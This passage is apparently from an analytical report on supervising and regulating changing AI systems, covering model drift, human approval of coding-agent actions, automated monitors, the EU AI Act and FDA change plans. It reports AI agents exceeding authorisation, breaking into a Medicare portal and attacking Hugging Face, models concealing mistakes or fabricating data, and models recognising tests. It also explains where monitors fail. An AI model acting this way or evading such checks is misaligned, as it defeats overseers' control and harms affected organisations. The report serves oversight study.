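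Developers can also prepare a model for drift before they freeze it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) combines older models with limited current data to construct a range of plausible future conditions, then trains a model for the worst of them. On suicide-risk records from two American health systems, this method made performance more stable through the pandemic and a change in diagnostic codes. It helps only when future conditions resemble those in the range.

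Consumer lending is among the hardest cases. The economy changes, repayments take a year or more to observe, interest rates influence defaults, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither freezing the model nor retraining it often solves all of these problems. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, at standard rates, and use their repayments to check the model. It would lose money on some of those loans, but it would gain evidence not shaped by the model's predictions.

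## How human supervision changes as autonomy rises

A hospital can take months to notice that a model has drifted and still retrain it in time to help later patients. A person who supervises an agent may have only seconds before one of its actions does harm. In both cases the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act on the decision. If T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when it is too late to prevent the harm, supervision works only if

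t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

Suppose an agent is moving a company's files to a new server and mistakes a folder of contracts for duplicates.

| Stage | What the supervisor must do | How greater autonomy makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the agent is about to delete the folder | The agent stops less often to show its work, and the deletion is one of thousands of actions |
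| Understand | Work out that the folder isn't a duplicate | The agent chose the earlier steps, so the supervisor has to reconstruct them |
| Decide | Choose whether to stop the whole move or only the deletion | The agent has usually been right, so its choice looks safe |
| Act in time | Stop the agent before it empties the folder | The agent works faster than a person, which shortens T |

When a person is in the loop, the system waits for their approval before acting, so they have no deadline. A person on the loop can stop an action only by vetoing it before it happens. The other difficulties of supervision affect both.

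### Losing track of an automated system

People who watch a system work tend to know less about what is happening than people who do the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules taken from human experts. When the expert system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions.

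Boredom and loss of skill could both reduce a supervisor's awareness, but Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause in their experiment was the change from active to passive processing. A navigator who chooses a route has to compare distances and obstacles, while one who watches a program choose can see the same information without using it. People who kept more control lost much less awareness, which is a reason to leave supervisors some real decisions even if the system could make all of them.

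Recent evidence from driving at SAE level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road, fits this account. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour, killing three people. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

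In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. During the last five, he glanced at the road three times, for one second in total, and spent the rest looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand what the system could and couldn't do. The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation.

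The Ford tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and warned him twice in the 30 seconds before the crash, but even a very short glance at the road reset its timer. Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, expects such systems to add up repeated glances away from the road and to reset only after the driver has looked ahead for two seconds. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. She was also impaired and speeding, so automation was only one of several causes.

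Two crashes can't show whether hands-free driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but the NTSB also cites studies of ordinary drivers, who turned to other activities more often at level 2 than when driving manually. They did so considerably more with a later generation of one carmaker's system, which could steer for longer without a break. Improving the automation can therefore make drivers supervise it less well. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises similar evidence that drivers' gaze wanders more, and rests less on the centre of the road, when the car is steering.

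Taking over from an automated system is also hard. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers who had let the car steer drove less steadily after taking control to avoid an obstacle. Automatic steering breaks the usual link between what drivers see and how they move their hands.

People are especially likely to miss rare dangers. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched very short clips of driving, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In a separate study, where half the clips contained a hazard, people could identify hazards with 80% accuracy from clips of less than half a second. Supervising a reliable system is more like the first study, because the system rarely makes mistakes.

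### Approving commands one at a time

A coding agent that asks for permission stops and waits for its user to answer, an advantage the driver in San Antonio did not have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the most direct evidence on how well people use that pause. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

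The 97% approval rate for commands alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 1 command in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%. People can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with safety. Still, the gap between the approval rates for commands and plans suggests that people engage more with plans, which are fewer and easier to relate to what they want.

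Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study to test whether people read permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check, in which a language model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session. Showing people fewer requests would probably help, but not enough to make their approval a reliable safeguard.

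The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and approving the command never caused any damage. Developers might read more carefully with a real customer database at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether people become more alert after a close call.

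A check can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the check, reports that that version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's ordinary internal work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

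Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two modes. People who chose the automated check may have had different habits or safer projects. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer than it was.

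### How small risks add up

A low rate of harmful actions can still make a long session risky. If p is the chance that any one action is harmful and gets past review, the chance of at least one such action in a session of n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Without review, the probability p that an action is harmful and isn't caught is 0.001. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions lowers p to 0.000864, and a check that catches 89% lowers it to 0.00011.

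| Review | At least one harmful action in 200 | At least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 63% |
| Human, at the study's rate | 16% | 58% |
| Automated, at the study's rate | 2% | 10% |

Human review at this rate makes little difference, and the automated check leaves a risk that grows with session length. An agent working overnight could easily take thousands of actions.

The formula assumes that actions are independent, so one harmful action getting through doesn't make the next more likely to get through. But real errors often share a cause. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may issue ten harmful commands in a row, and a check that makes the same mistake will allow all ten. If harmful actions always came in runs of ten, at the same average rate, only about 2% of unreviewed 200-action sessions would contain any, but each of those would contain about ten.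 The formula would therefore overstate how many sessions involve harm and understate how severe the harm is in those sessions.

Shared errors also make a second reviewer less useful. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of these. They caught 6, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some of the commands seem to have looked harmless to both the testers and the model.

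An automated check can also make the same mistakes as the agent it supervises. In most of the misses Anthropic examined for the earlier version, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the agent and the check can both mistake a request to clean up a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's shared history. To make shared mistakes less likely, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the check, so that the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe.

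### Alternatives to approving every step

Reviewing a plan uses people's attention better, because one decision covers many actions and the supervisor makes it while the purpose of the work is still clear. It also keeps the supervisor actively involved, which should reduce the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris described. But a step can go wrong even when the plan is sound. "Remove unused files" may look reasonable in a plan, and any harm comes later, when the agent decides which files are unused. Plan review therefore needs a way to stop the agent if it departs from the plan or interprets it too broadly.

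Limits on permissions work even if nobody is paying attention. An agent that has no password for the live database can't erase it. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. If the agent had lacked the power to grant that role, the check would not have been necessary.

People find limits on agents inconvenient because someone has to configure each new tool and many tasks need internet access. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

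Supervisors can also favour actions they can reverse, which increases T. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them. The mode does check actions such as deleting cloud storage or sending data outside the company. Someone must still notice a mistake while the old copy exists, and restoring a copy doesn't undo a leak of information.

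The remaining option is to monitor the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. Experienced users already do some of this by approving actions automatically and interrupting when necessary. Claude Code uses both an automated monitor and a human one. After the automated monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask a person for approval again. If no person is present, the software ends the session. A log that someone reads the next morning isn't enough, because monitoring has to catch a problem before the action takes effect, or at least before the damage spreads.

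These methods work best together. A company could approve the agent's plan, give the agent access only to the files it needs, keep backups and let an automated check handle routine commands. People could then concentrate on the few irreversible actions. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own results show how badly people do this. That advice is more plausible if requests to approve such changes are rare and look different from routine ones.

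### Supervising teams of agents

A supervisor can't follow every member of a large team of agents and might hope that the agents will check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

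Each team had a manager and eight coders, who wrote separate parts of the program. No program could both catch enough sepsis cases and keep costs low enough to meet the goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and treating just 27 people brought the average cost to $1,445.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A supervisor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's performance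 on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be somebody else's job. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients and, once they knew, to try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had done these three things.

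This is an association, and it relies on another language model's labels for the agents' behaviour. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams to the level of single agents.

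Limiting permissions makes it easier to control agents by keeping them within their assigned parts, but many agents in this study left faults alone because they stayed within those parts. Narrow limits for most of a team therefore work better if an agent or a person has the job and the authority to examine the combined result.

### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

Supervision can also fail at the company that built the agent. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed.

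| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check | 84 |
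| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and about another month to report it. The prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained patient records or personal information, but the prime minister still complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

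Human supervision failed at other stages when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams observed misaligned activity by agents in late May but did not raise the alarm. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

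Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, three days after it had contacted Hugging Face.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised to disclose such cases more systematically (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). In some of the cases, models had tried to conceal mistakes or had fabricated data. OpenAI also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In October it disclosed four more cases, including two that it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026,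 *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The six September cases occurred during training or evaluation, so they don't show how often customers' agents misbehave. The Medicare breach still shows the risk of relying on logs. OpenAI's logs were enough to find it eventually, but the agent had finished weeks before anyone checked them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

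The article's detailed requirements roughly match the four stages of supervision. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, understand its abilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all. They also need a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in worse condition than before.

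Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is weak protection. The driver in San Antonio seemed to know the limits of his car's automation but still barely looked at the road. To counter this bias, providers would do better to give overseers fewer, more meaningful decisions and test whether they catch planted errors.

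The article requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system also tie oversight to the level of autonomy.

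Neither text explains how oversight should change as autonomy rises. The evidence from coding agents suggests that if more autonomy brought more approval requests, people would soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense for a provider to add stronger limits, faster monitoring and easier reversal as it removes approval steps, and to show that people can make the remaining decisions well.

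Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second person who already knows the first one's answer may repeat it without checking.

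## Assessing risk when a system can change after approval

Article 14 concerns people who watch a system while it works, but approval comes earlier and rests largely on tests that regulators and customers may rely on for years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. This approach suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker retrains every month.

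### What a test before release establishes

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that looks for sepsis in patients' records. Before release, the company tested the program on 10,000 old records, and it caught 90% of the sepsis cases. In the formula y = f(x; w, c), the company held f, w and c fixed and drew x from one collection of records. The result is good evidence about that version, with those settings, on patients like those. A test of an agent also fixes its tools and permissions, so the test covers a smaller share of what users will later do with the agent.

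Several kinds of change can make the result out of date, and an assessor has to look for each in a different place.

| What changes after the test | Example | How an assessor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider releases a retrained model under the same name | Rerun a stored set of cases |
| Instructions or memory | An agent saves a note that refunds please customers | Run the same cases with and without the notes |
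| Tools and permissions | A user connects the agent to a bank account | Read the permission settings |
| Inputs or right answers | A hospital starts to admit sicker patients | Compare recent records and outcomes with the test data |
| Purpose | Staff use a meeting scheduler to rank job applicants | Sample what users ask for |

Tests can also miss problems that were there from the start. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Drift had little time to cause those early recalls, so the original evidence had probably missed something. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices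 doesn't prove that they worked well, since a recall requires somebody to notice a fault.

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its test results may be misleading even on the day of the test. Ordinary software has produced misleading results this way. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had written software for its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

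Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn what tests look like without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. If it does, adding more test cases will only give a more precise measure of how it behaves when tested. An assessor would do better to build tests from records of real sessions and check the results against what the system does in use.

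### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The maker of a medical device in the United States normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that improved its model every few months would have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise some changes in advance. The maker describes them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

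The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

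The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change, including where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, what score the new version must reach and how users will hear about the change. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

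One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) must not fall below the original's by more than a margin set in advance. If it passes, the maker updates the label, tells users and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

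Suppose the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The maker can't add that claim without a new application, because the plan had no method for testing such predictions. The FDA is similarly strict about the protocol. In another of its examples, a maker of ventilator software makes a change that was in its plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it also needs a new application.

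The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could accumulate. If each update were allowed to be 3 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. If the same margin were measured from the original, the second update would fail.

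The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the device automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. It has not committed to accepting such plans in general. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

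### Fibresolve's second version

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the results of both networks. If those details are missing, the system uses version 1.

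The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

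The protocol allowed version 2 to be up to 10 points worse than version 1, and it passed because the intervals rule out a loss that large. Both intervals include zero, so they don't show that version 2 is better. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 cases, and version 1 found 34.

A 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds 41% of cases. A version that truly found 32% would still count as no worse, although 83 cases would rarely be enough to prove that. Lung capacity was also missing for 29 patients, so version 1 handled them in both runs and the results for those patients were guaranteed to agree.

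Data from these 300 patients had already supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing the data is cheap and makes the comparison fair. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, argue that it is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision, but acknowledge that it isn't an independent validation. If a company tests many updates on the same patients' data, it will tend to keep the ones that happen to suit those patients, and the scores will gradually overstate how well the system works.

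Fibresolve's plan was broad enough to allow a new kind of network and new inputs, but people still designed, tested and released the update as a single change, about two years after authorisation. The case shows that plans work for occasional upgrades, but it has little bearing on devices that learn continuously.

### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers see this as a missed opportunity, because a plan lets a maker improve a device quickly while setting out in advance how to limit the risks. Makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, and the researchers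 could not identify what was holding the others back.

More radiology AI devices are being cleared with predetermined change control plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 such devices by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. None of their public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a preset level of drift that would trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't see them.

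Most medical AI devices on the market therefore stay fixed until their makers go back to the regulator. The FDA had cleared or authorised over 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, but *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI, states that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider may carry out this assessment itself. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

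Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn and to its performance also don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Because the wording covers performance as well as the system, a provider that only says "the model will retrain monthly" has probably not done enough. It would also have to state how the results may change, for example that the error rate will not exceed a certain level for any group of applicants.

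For example, if the supplier of a bank's credit-scoring system planned monthly retraining with such limits, and the new versions stay within them, no new assessment is needed. If the supplier adds an unplanned data source that makes the system less accurate for some applicants, a new assessment is probably needed. A recession that makes the model inaccurate does not trigger reassessment, however much performance falls, because the definition covers a change "to an AI system", not a change in the world around it.

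Stored memory is harder to classify. A provider can foresee that an agent will save notes but not what they will contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be, and calls the FDA's plans the most developed outside model. If regulators follow that model, a general statement that the agent will learn from experience won't be enough.

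The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change these provisions. It replaces the third paragraph of Article 43 but not the fourth, and does not change Article 15, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The correction that Ensign and colleagues devised for police records would be one such measure. The duty doesn't cover frozen systems, but these can also distort the records they produce, and any system later trained on those records will inherit the distortion.

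### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, and to check whether the system still complies. This monitoring is the Act's means of detecting drift. Where relevant, providers must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

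Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

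The reporting deadline starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider can notice an incident late and still meet the deadline. Under a rule like Article 73, the weeks OpenAI took to discover its agent's Medicare breach would not have counted. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to report the breach, so it would have missed the 15-day deadline by at least two weeks.

Incident reports also miss slow declines. *AEGIS* criticizes the FDA's adverse event database for this, because gradual degradation isn't a reportable event. The EU's definition has a similar weakness. If a screening program starts to miss 15% of cases instead of 10%, each missed patient looks much like the ones it missed before, so the extra harm appears only when somebody adds up the misses.

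None of this is fully in operation yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services |
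| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the classification of high-risk systems and Article 15. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside those sections, so they have probably applied formally since August 2026, though they have little to apply to until the classification takes effect.

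One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that providers could follow to comply. The European Parliament counts one so far, a quality management standard published in October 2026. The others are still in development.

### Software updates in cars

The AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, where regulators have been dealing with updates for longer. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021 and applies in the EU, Japan and many other countries, covers the updating process as well as the vehicle. An approval authority first audits the carmaker's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

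For every update, the carmaker must then determine and record whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it doesn't, the carmaker can release it. Otherwise, the carmaker has to ask the authority whether the existing approval can be extended or the vehicle needs a new one. An identification number links the approved software to each relevant regulation, so an inspector can check which version a car is running. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state.

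This approach is more flexible than the FDA's because the carmaker doesn't have to predict its updates years ahead. But it depends heavily on the carmaker's judgement of which updates matter, which is difficult when the software is a neural network. Retraining a pedestrian detector on night-time images might make it worse in rain, and the carmaker wouldn't know until it had tested for that. The identification number is also only reliable if the software stays fixed between updates. If a car learned from its own driving, its behaviour would change without a change in the number.

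The UN's newest rules cover automated driving systems in general. A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote that June. The text requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Track and road tests check that argument. After release, manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems, so approval no longer depends only on evidence from before the sale.

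### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Monitoring is only useful if it can detect a decline soon enough, and this depends on how many true cases occur. Suppose a program for detecting a disease had a sensitivity of 90% at approval, and a hospital wants to know if it falls to 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. A standard formula gives the number of true cases it needs:

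n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity (0.90) and p₁ the new one (0.85). The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a test that looks only for a fall. The number 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The result is just over 252, so the hospital needs 253 true cases. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means 253 / 0.02 = 12,650 patients.

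At 200 patients a day, the hospital would need about nine weeks to see 12,650 patients. It would also need a reliable diagnosis for all of them, including those the program cleared, because otherwise it wouldn't know whom the program had missed. Over those nine weeks, a fall from 90% to 85% would mean about 38 missed patients instead of 25.

Now suppose the provider updates the program every week. Each version is used on 1,400 patients, of whom 28 have the disease. By the same formula, 28 cases are enough to detect a drop in sensitivity only if it falls to about 74%. Pooling nine weeks of data restores the number of cases but mixes results from nine versions. If eight versions caught 90% of cases and one caught 60%, the average would be 87%, and the hospital might never discover that one version was worse.

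Testing more often also creates more false alarms. A hospital that ran a separate test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the program never got worse. The hospital could require stronger evidence before acting, but it would then need even more cases.

Running the old and new versions side by side on the same patients is much more efficient, because the difference between their sensitivities depends only on the patients they disagree on. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on about 10 of 300 patients. At that rate, a hospital comparing them on 12,650 patients would need to establish the true diagnosis for only about 420 of them. This method shows which version is better, but it can't detect drift that harms both equally, so the hospital would still need to check some patients the versions agree on.

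Rare harms are even harder to assess. If a system has caused no harm in n independent uses, the highest plausible rate of harm at the 95% confidence level is about 3/n. Showing that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 harm-free uses. Cursor's code-completion model gets that many requests in about a minute, though Cursor can count only the harms it finds out about. The hospital's program would take four years to reach that many uses, and weekly updates would replace it more than 200 times in that period.

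When a system changes often, assurance against rare harms has to come from a reason to believe that its versions share the property that matters, such as a drug pump's built-in dose limit, which no update to the model can override. Counting failures, whether in tests before release or through monitoring afterwards, cannot provide that assurance.

### General-purpose agents

Rules based on planned changes require a provider to list the changes, test each one and keep the intended use the same. All of this is difficult for a general-purpose agent. Suppose an assistant offers 20 optional tools, including email, a calendar and payments, and each user chooses which to connect. That allows 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, without counting differences in users' instructions or the assistant's saved notes. The provider can test a few hundred of them. It can also test each tool separately, but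 those tests can miss risks that arise when tools are combined. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send email is more dangerous than an agent with only one of those abilities.

A system's purpose is the biggest difficulty, because users can change it with one sentence. A personnel manager might ask an assistant that normally schedules meetings to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The assistant's weights, tools and settings would stay the same. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose this way can become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess it.

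Under the amended Article 25, as published on EUR-Lex, the original provider must help such a company by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Any provider of a general assistant has good reason to put that in its terms of use. The company would then have to assess a system whose inner workings it can't see, and it might not realise that it had become a provider.

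The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover part of the gap. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. But these duties concern the model, and its original provider cannot assess the tools, notes and instructions that each customer will add.

A plan could describe limits on an agent instead of the changes within them. For a customer service agent that learns from its own notes, the provider might specify that:

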